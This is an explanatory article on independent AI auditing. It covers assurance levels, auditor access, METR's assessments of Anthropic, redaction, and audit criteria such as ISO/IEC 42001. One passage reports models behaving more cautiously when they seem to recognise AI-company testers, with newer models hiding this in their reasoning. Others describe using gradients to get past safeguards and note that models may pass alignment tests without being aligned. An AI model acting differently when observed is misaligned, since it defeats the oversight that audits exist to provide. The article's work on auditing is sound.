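# Independent auditing and assurance of AI: who assesses, what makes an audit trustworthy, and whether societal risks can be assessed at scale

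## What is an independent AI audit, and who takes part in one?

An independent AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by someone who neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor compares the system with stated criteria, such as a law or a technical standard, and reports a conclusion that others can act on. Financial audits work in a similar way, and much of the vocabulary comes from accounting. AI developers make claims about the safety, accuracy and fairness of their systems, and they usually hold most of the evidence for those claims.

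*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey from the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that writers often treat auditing, impact assessment, red teaming, evaluation and assurance as interchangeable. *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper by the accounting firm EY and two accountants' bodies, lists even investigative journalism among the things that people sometimes call an audit. To see how the terms differ, suppose a company sells software for scoring job applicants and tells employers that the software treats men and women equally.

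### The terms, applied to a hiring tool

An *evaluation* is a test or measurement of what a system does. For example, someone runs the hiring tool on 2,000 old applications, half from men and half from women, and it recommends 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the tool selects women at 0.8 times the rate of men. This ratio alone doesn't settle the company's claim, because nobody has yet decided how close to 1 it must be.

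*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI developers, distinguishes evaluation from *verification*, which means confirming that a specific statement is true. For instance, an outsider could verify that the seller ran the fairness test it advertises, and ran it on the version it now sells.

*Red teaming* is adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave. They might submit the same CV twice, adding a two-year break for childcare to one copy, and check whether its score falls. Bogen points out that red teams can have different aims. A search for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who can try anything they like, while a test of one known safeguard works better with specialists and a fixed protocol. If the team finds nothing, that may only mean it had the wrong people or too little time. *Red Teaming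 AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats the practice as one part of a wider testing programme and recommends that teams also look at slower effects, such as changes in how users behave. With the hiring tool, for example, women might hear about the software and stop applying, which no test on old applications could detect.

In an *impact assessment*, people work out whom a system could affect and how badly, ideally before anyone uses it. They start from the people affected rather than the seller's claim, so they may find harms the claim doesn't mention. For example, a blind applicant may be unable to complete the online form, regardless of how the tool treats men and women.

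An *audit* assesses the claim itself. The auditor decides what "equally" means, gathers evidence (which may include all of the above), and reaches a formal conclusion. *Assurance* means both the justified confidence that results and the work of producing it. Usage varies here too. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for those combined with a review of the company's processes, partly because "audit" suggests something punitive and after the fact.

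*Certification* is a formal statement that a product, company or person meets a standard. The seller of the hiring tool could print the certifier's mark on its brochure. *Accreditation* is a statement by a higher body that the assessor is competent and impartial. It helps an employer judge whether to believe the auditor, but it isn't evidence about the hiring tool itself. Certification marks influence how the public judges technology. In focus groups for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), people relied on shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. At that time the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

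### Three roles and four parts

Every audit has three roles. The *assessed company* answers for the thing under examination, the *assessor* examines it, and the *relying party* acts on the result. Accountants call them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users, as defined in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. In the example, the seller is the assessed company, and the relying parties are the employers who might buy the tool and a regulator who reads the report. The standard calls whoever hires the assessor the engaging party. This can be the seller, even though it has the most to gain from a good result.

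An audit also has four parts: a subject, criteria, evidence and an opinion. The *subject* is whatever the auditor examines, and it must be narrowly defined because an opinion on version 3 of the hiring tool doesn't carry over to version 4. The subject can also be the seller's staff and procedures rather than the software. EY distinguishes three kinds of assessment: governance (whether the seller has people and procedures to catch bias), conformity (whether the tool complies with the law) and performance (how accurate and even-handed its scores are). The results can differ, since a company that does well on governance could still sell a biased tool.

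*Criteria* are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject, and the choice of criteria can decide the outcome. Suppose that 500 of the men and 400 of the women in the same 2,000 applications were qualified, and that the tool recommended only qualified applicants. It then picked 300 of the 500 qualified men and 240 of the 400 qualified women, or 60% of each group. An auditor whose criterion is equal selection rates would reject the seller's claim, while one whose criterion is equal treatment of qualified applicants would accept it. The second criterion also depends on who decided which applicants were qualified, and if a biased manager did, the benchmark is biased too.

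*Evidence* is the information behind the conclusion. Under the accountants' standard, assessors judge it by its quantity ("sufficiency") and quality ("appropriateness"). A million log entries would be enough in quantity but of little use if they left out the applicants' sex. The standard also distinguishes two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the company, does the measuring, and the assessor judges whether the resulting figure is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the assessor does the measuring. Omissions count as misstatements, so a seller who dropped part-time applicants from the figures would have misstated them even if every remaining number were right.

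The *opinion* is the assessor's formal conclusion on whether the subject meets the criteria, and it states how confident the assessor is. If there isn't enough evidence to support an opinion, and a qualified conclusion would be inadequate, the standard requires the assessor to disclaim any conclusion or, where the law allows, to withdraw.

The standard excludes consulting from assurance work, so a count of auditors should leave out firms that only give advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, but its definition included consulting, training and software tools. Of those firms, 225 were AI developers and only 84 were specialists in assurance. The number that could give an independent opinion on another organisation's hiring tool was presumably much smaller than 524.

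### First, second and third parties

A seller that tests its own hiring tool is carrying out a *first-party* assessment. An employer that tests the tool before signing the contract is carrying out a *second-party* assessment, since it has a stake in the deal. A *third-party* assessor has neither role and examines the tool for the benefit of others. Laws that require an assessment don't always require an outside assessor. According to EY's summary, the European Union's AI Act relies on self-assessment and requires a third party only for certain applications.

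A third-party auditor may also have little independence. Bogen describes three degrees of independence. The lowest is self-assessment. The middle degree is verification of what the company presents by a credible outsider who is reasonably disinterested in the result. At the highest degree, nobody constrains the questions the assessor asks or how the assessor describes the findings. A third-party auditor whose contract lets the seller choose the questions does not reach the highest degree.

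More independent assessors tend to have less access. Brundage and colleagues observe that insiders can see a great deal but have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may have no such conflict but be unable to see enough. They report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading AI models had the same access as ordinary users.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use two standard levels of confidence and word their opinions differently for each. For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor does enough work to reduce the risk of approving a false claim to an acceptably low level, then states a view directly, such as "In our opinion, the tool selected qualified men and women at equal rates during the period we examined." For *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the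 claim is materially wrong. This opinion is worded negatively, such as "Nothing we saw gives us reason to believe that the seller's figures are materially misstated."

The standard leaves the choice of procedures largely to the auditor's professional judgement. For the hiring tool, a limited assurance engagement might consist of interviewing the seller's engineers, reading their test report and recalculating the ratios from a summary table. A reasonable assurance engagement might require the auditor to draw a fresh sample from the logs, run the tool again, check where the data on applicants' sex came from, and find out who can change the model without telling anyone. Even a limited assurance engagement must raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential".

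A hurried buyer could easily miss the difference. The negative wording calls for more caution, because "nothing came to our attention" is easier to write the less an auditor has looked. Brundage and colleagues propose a longer, four-level scale for the leading AI developers. At the lowest level the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. They consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. A benchmark score alone belongs on neither scale, because nobody has given an opinion on whether criteria were met.

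### Why outsiders, and why some people doubt them

The oldest argument for using outside auditors is that AI developers have a conflict of interest. They compete on speed and capability, and they also decide when their own systems are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what excessive self-certification can cause.

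Outsiders also know things that insiders don't. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists wider expertise and a greater diversity of approaches among the benefits of using third parties, alongside fewer conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also values third parties, because a different method can show whether a safety conclusion holds up and because outside specialists add capacity during busy periods of testing. Adding capacity is closer to hiring extra staff than to auditing, since the specialists aren't checking a claim for anyone else. There is some evidence that outside testing works. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them.

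The public has no way to check some claims about AI systems. For example, a rejected applicant sees only one decision, so they can't compute a selection rate. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation. An auditor can read the confidential details and report a conclusion from them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on which risks are key. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc. A newer difficulty is that models may behave differently depending on who seems to be testing them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which the nonprofit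 laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised the person.

A more ordinary objection is that deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues concede that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones bear an expense that their rivals avoid. Small firms may be unable to pay. Trade secrets are another problem, because a company that opens its files will want a say in what the auditor publishes. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators broad access and the right to publish, he reserved the right to redact proprietary and security-sensitive material, though not findings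 that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

False comfort is probably the most serious worry, because it can make an audit worse than no audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that customers may take a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from strict rules about who can do audits, but the hiring tool example supports the warning. An audit of how the tool treats men and women doesn't cover age, race or disability, and an employer who sees the word "audited" may skip the check that would have caught a problem there. Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for decades, as much of the public believes that an audit guarantees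 the absence of fraud, which auditors don't promise.

### A short history

Outside tests of commercial AI systems drew wide attention in the 2010s, and the companies had usually not asked for them. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica checked a commercial score that US courts used to predict reoffending against what defendants went on to do. In 2018, the Gender Shades study tested companies' face-analysis software on people of different skin tones. Audits became mandatory for some companies in 2023, when New York City began to enforce its requirement for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and the European Union's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms, which must undergo an independent audit every year.

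In 2026 attention turned to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, laws in three US states now provide the groundwork for auditing these companies. On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a White House accord that includes independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the arrangement as self-regulatory, and Desai noted that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor. In December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the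 auditors to finish.

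## What does an AI auditor do, from the contract to the published opinion?

An auditor hired under the December pledge will start with a contract. Then, in much the same order as in a financial audit, the auditor obtains access, gathers evidence, decides whether it is sufficient, shows the company a draft, publishes an opinion and later checks whether that opinion still holds. Frontier developers and their assessors have no settled procedure for this. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

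### Agreeing what to examine

The company and the auditor first have to agree on why the company is using a third party. The Frontier Model Forum's reasons include trying a different method and adding capacity at busy times, and these call for different contracts. Extra testers can follow the company's own plan, but an assessor checking a conclusion by another method must be free to choose that method. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and criteria where necessary, not just validate the company's.

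An auditor can also reach a wrong conclusion because the audit's scope is too narrow. Suppose an auditor tests a public chatbot, finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and concludes that the developer poses little cyber risk. The developer's staff might be using a stronger model without those refusals, or its security might be weak enough for someone to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part as if it were the whole. They recommend that auditors examine a company's hardware and governance as well as its software, and cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A single audit can cover less if other audits fill the gaps.

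### What each grade of access allows

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much to show and to whom. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

With *black-box access*, the lowest grade, an assessor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, as an ordinary user does. One bad answer is enough to prove that a fault exists, but good answers are much weaker evidence that there is none. If an assessor draws *n* prompts at random from real use and sees no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the rate could be as high as 0.03%, which for a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would mean 30,000 failures a day. This limit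 applies only to ordinary use, because attackers don't choose prompts at random.

The best-known argument for going further comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They give several reasons why querying alone falls short:

- Results on the inputs an auditor happened to try may not generalise to others.
- The auditor can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the model may have refused or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model without the filter.
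- Methods that try to explain a model's behaviour from its outputs alone are often unreliable.
- A list of bad answers gives developers little help in fixing the cause.

*White-box access* lets the assessor see and use the model's internals. These include its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how the output would change if an input value or a weight changed slightly). With gradients, the assessor can calculate which changes to the input would push the model furthest towards a forbidden answer, which is much more efficient than guessing at wordings that might get past a safeguard. An assessor with the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it a little more on a small set of examples. If a dangerous ability returns after brief fine-tuning, the developer's safety training had probably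 hidden the ability without removing it. White-box access therefore helps the assessor judge how robust a safeguard is, and sometimes why it fails.

Casper and colleagues use the term *outside-the-box access* for everything around the model, such as code, documents, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. If a model scores 90% on a medical exam, an assessor who can only query the model will struggle to tell whether it learned medicine or memorised the questions, but one who can search the training data may find the exam there. Documents and interviews also help an assessor find out whether the company tested the version it released and whether anybody overruled a warning.

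*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, mainly because querying yields concrete evidence about the system being audited, while a policy document yields evidence about what the company intended. Querying also works whatever is inside the model, lets the auditor test situations that haven't arisen yet, and exposes fewer secrets. The paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since models may answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, because an auditor needs both to read the files and to run the system.

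Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether "we found no dangerous capability" followed a week of prompting the model or a month of testing with access to its weights.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much access the auditor has and how much the auditor takes on trust.

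At AAL-1, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. A reader learns how that system behaves, if the company's information was accurate. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public material than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. An AAL-2 auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and interview the people who objected, where an AAL-1 auditor would accept a written summary. The opinion can then cover how the company manages risk as well as how one product behaves. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

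At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. A reader could have high confidence in the result unless the company had set out to deceive the auditor.

AAL-4 removes that exception, so an auditor would need to know that the records of a training run are genuine and that the company isn't running another one elsewhere. Since neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, Brundage and colleagues want developers and funders to pay for research and pilot audits at both levels.

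The scale is useful mainly because it separates how favourable a result is from how well the evidence supports it. A company could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-2 without changing anything, because the second auditor checked a statement that the first had accepted.

### Gathering evidence from people and documents

AI researchers know model testing better than any other part of an audit. Far fewer methods exist for examining the organisation around the model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes one of the few that researchers have tried on real systems, a four-part toolkit built by a team of six at Carnegie Mellon University. An assessor uses the parts roughly in order.

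The first part is a responsibility matrix, a grid showing who should do what at each stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring it in use. It covers leaders, designers, developers, the people who deploy the system, its users and the communities it affects. The second part is an interview protocol with separate questions for each group. Together, they can reveal gaps that no single document would. For example, they could show that nobody is monitoring a hiring tool for bias because its developers and the employers using it each think the other is doing so.

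The third part is a maturity matrix, a rubric for comparing the system with good practice. The assessor uses it to grade the process people followed and the results they got, drawing on data, models and test results as well as the interviews. The fourth part is a report template, modelled on accountants' reports, with room for recommendations.

The team tried the toolkit on a system that tags business documents at a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers also interviewed six practitioners with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They concluded that the toolkit could reveal problems specific to each system and work in very different organisations. They also learned that assessors need flexibility in how they apply it and that the timing of an assessment matters.

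This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only the toolkit's designers tried it, and the six practitioners judged how usable it seemed without running an assessment. The team defines effectiveness as a causal link between using the toolkit and getting the desired result, such as diagnosing a fault, and two trials without a comparison can't establish that link. The researchers also assume that a better process leads to a better system, which the toolkit doesn't test, and they acknowledge that proving this would take long studies across many fields.

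### Judging the evidence and hearing the company

An auditor can agree with a claim and still reject the company's case for it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

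Part of the case rested on a survey of how people inside Anthropic used the model. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only what Anthropic presented.

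The company normally sees a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues want it to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In practice, companies can have much wider rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted any passage or vetoed the whole review, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

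Brundage and colleagues say a good published report sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. It also lists the assumptions behind the opinion, so that the opinion no longer holds if one of them fails. Because a developer may change its model within days, they suggest three kinds of follow-up: periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

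METR did a simple follow-up to its review of the February report. After Anthropic planned corrections, METR wrote an updated review to account for them and promised another if the final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. It kept the original review online and recommended reading that version, because it covered the report as Anthropic had first submitted it. Without the original review, readers would not have known that an outsider had to ask for the sounder argument.

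### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had much more access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. If AI speeds up its own development, developers have less time to find and fix problems between one model and the next.

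According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the data covered unreleased models and included employee surveys, but that METR could not freely use the unreleased models or Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment, as is its policy. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations but accepts access and free model use from developers.

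METR concluded that, on tasks where success is easy to define, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

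The confidence interval covers only statistical noise within one method. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

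METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR stressed that the 80% estimate is very uncertain, but it was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration.

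This probably falls between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. The team looked well beyond a single system and saw a lot of private data, but Anthropic supplied the data. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should see compute allocation, and it would help outsiders judge whether a company's use of resources matches its public statements. METR did tell readers about the change.

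### What redaction does to the finding

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", but had left METR free to publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

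A reader can still conclude that a team with relevant skills and unusual access believes the pace has roughly doubled, and that Anthropic did not stop it from publishing that belief. The reader can also see METR's benchmark estimates and how much they depend on the method. The 80% guess is much harder to assess, since the redacted material presumably bears most directly on causes. METR acknowledged that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Such evidence particularly needs review by a second expert who might disagree, which the redactions prevent.

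The amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only its risk report, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, for which METR had seen far more.

The subject of the assessment made heavy redaction likely, because the best evidence on how fast a laboratory is improving, and why, is also what its competitors most want. An audit of whether a hiring tool treats men and women equally has less of this problem, because a rival can learn little from selection rates about how to build a better product.

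Readers of a public version can mistake a close call for a clear no, even if everything in it is true. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

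METR considered the consequences in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment. The review is nearer to an audit in the strict sense, because METR checked Anthropic's claim against a threshold that Anthropic had set. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

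### Secrets, security and what to do about them

Companies object to deep access mainly because trade secrets could reach competitors and because every assessor with sensitive files becomes another target for thieves. Assessors are usually smaller and less well defended than the developers. METR (2026) reported two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

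The obvious remedy is to bring the assessor to the data. Casper and colleagues describe secure sites where auditors can work on the company's premises, and interfaces for running white-box tests while the weights stay on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. An AI system could read and summarize material too sensitive even for that, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already resembles a secure site. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff have company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses.

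Working this way reduces the risk of leaks, but the assessor then depends on the company for a desk, a laptop and permission to come back. METR recognised that it could lose future access, to Anthropic or to others, if it criticised redactions. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

A secure room protects information during the audit, and the usual proposal for protecting it at publication is a *confidential annex*. The public gets a summary or a redacted report, while a smaller group gets everything. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the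 UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on grounds of commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is strong on leaks to rivals, because a committee does not build AI models. It is weaker on security, since each new copy adds some risk and members would need technical advisers to understand the contents. A simpler safeguard is to let the assessor judge the redactions. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on whether its models might engage in sabotage, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both drafts can say whether the cuts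 would mislead anyone. Reviewers don't always make this judgment. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence and that the reviewers had not examined whether it was right to leave this evidence out.

*Staged disclosure* spreads the release of information over time. An assessor might begin with documents and ask for the weights only if something looks wrong, so that fewer sensitive files are shared. A company could also put an expiry date on each redaction, so that details of a training method become public once competitors have caught up. The drawback is the delay. If progress really has doubled in speed, evidence that comes out a year late will describe models whose release has already been decided.

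In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection to relying on any private judgement. Auditing works well when companies make standard claims and everyone agrees how to check them. Cotra argues that neither condition holds for the risk of losing control of AI, because developers don't make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to pass the tests. A confidential annex might satisfy a committee, but researchers can't develop better methods and standards from evidence they aren't allowed to see.

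## Against which standards can an AI system be audited?

Cotra's objection is partly about criteria. An auditor with complete access to a model still needs criteria to judge it against, and the audit can be no better than those criteria. If they require only that a company have a written policy on bias, even the most careful audit can show only whether the company has one.

Accountants check whether the criteria are suitable before they agree to do assurance work. Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria let different assessors reach reasonably consistent results on the same subject, and neutral criteria don't favour anyone. Most criteria for AI fall short on at least one of these points.

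### Four kinds of criteria

A *process standard* describes how a company should manage its work. It might require the seller of a hiring tool to assess the risk of bias, put a named person in charge of that risk and keep records. Auditors can apply the same process standard to almost any company, but it is less relevant to an employer or a rejected applicant, who mostly cares about what the tool does.

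A *required metric* is a number that a company must measure, with no rule about how high or low it may be. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires the ratio between groups' selection rates. The auditor confirms the calculation, and readers decide whether the result is acceptable.

An *outcome threshold* supplies the missing rule. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring tool, with a ratio of exactly 0.8, would just pass, but would fail if it had recommended one woman fewer. Thresholds give the clearest verdicts, but somebody has to justify the number, and companies then have a reason to aim only for that number.

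A *company promise* is a commitment that the company wrote itself, such as a frontier developer's safety framework. METR used one when it compared Anthropic's claim about automated research with Anthropic's own warning threshold. Promises can cover risks that no standard yet addresses, and several new US laws rely on them. But promises are the least neutral criteria, because a company can pass an audit by keeping a weak promise and can rewrite the promise before the next audit.

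### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who certify against it

The best-known process standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It specifies an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company controls its AI. The company first decides which of its activities the system covers. It then adopts an AI policy, assesses the risks, decides what to do about them, and separately assesses how its AI could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on topics such as data quality and the reporting of concerns, and the company must justify any it omits. The company must then monitor the results, audit itself, report to senior management and correct what goes wrong.

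The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum level of fairness. It lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable, within the law and its own policy.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 already set general rules for certifiers of management systems. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 added requirements for those who certify against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of this certification market as the reason for the competence criteria. The contents list published by ISO (2025) includes conflicts of interest, liability, the technical knowledge auditors need, checks between audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. A binding annex covers how long an audit should take, which matters because certifiers compete for clients and cutting audit days is an obvious way to offer a lower price.

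These rules should make 42001 certificates more comparable, but the subject of the audit is still the management system. A certified company can therefore release a harmful product. It may have correctly identified a danger and decided to accept it, or the product may belong to a part of the business that the certificate doesn't cover. Auditors also examine only a sample of records, so they may miss a project where staff ignored the procedure.

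### One chatbot, two verdicts

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and hires two auditors.

One auditor applies ISO/IEC 42001. The records show that staff identified dangerous dosage advice as a risk, tested for it every month and estimated that between 2% and 3% of answers were dangerous. Senior managers saw this figure and accepted it because the chatbot tells every user to check with a pharmacist, and they wrote down their reasons. The auditor may think this was a poor decision, but the pharmacy gets its certificate because it followed its procedures and the standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers.

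The other auditor applies an outcome threshold, under which no more than 1% of answers about medicines may be judged dangerous by two independent pharmacists. The auditor draws 2,000 of these answers at random from the logs, and the pharmacists judge 46 of them dangerous, or 2.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 1.6% to 3.0%). The whole interval lies above 1%, so the chatbot fails. If it gives 50,000 answers about medicines a month, about 1,150 are dangerous.

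Neither auditor made a mistake. A small developer might get the opposite results if its chatbot hardly ever gives dangerous advice but it has no risk register to show a certifier. For a customer asking about a child's dose, the threshold is clearly the better criterion, but the process audit is more useful for judging what will happen next month. If the pharmacy's supplier replaces the underlying model, the 2.3% figure will be out of date, and a company that tests every month is more likely to notice if the chatbot gets worse.

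The second auditor also has to test the whole system. The pharmacy's chatbot consists of a model, a set of instructions, a search tool and perhaps a filter, and a fault can arise from how they interact. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3% to the full system. Aviation certifiers, by contrast, expect evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement for the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft.

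Davis and colleagues also describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. No test of the model's answers could have predicted this failure. Criteria for auditing whole systems are still immature. Of the 58 documents on auditing integrated systems that the review covered, nearly two-thirds proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

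### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

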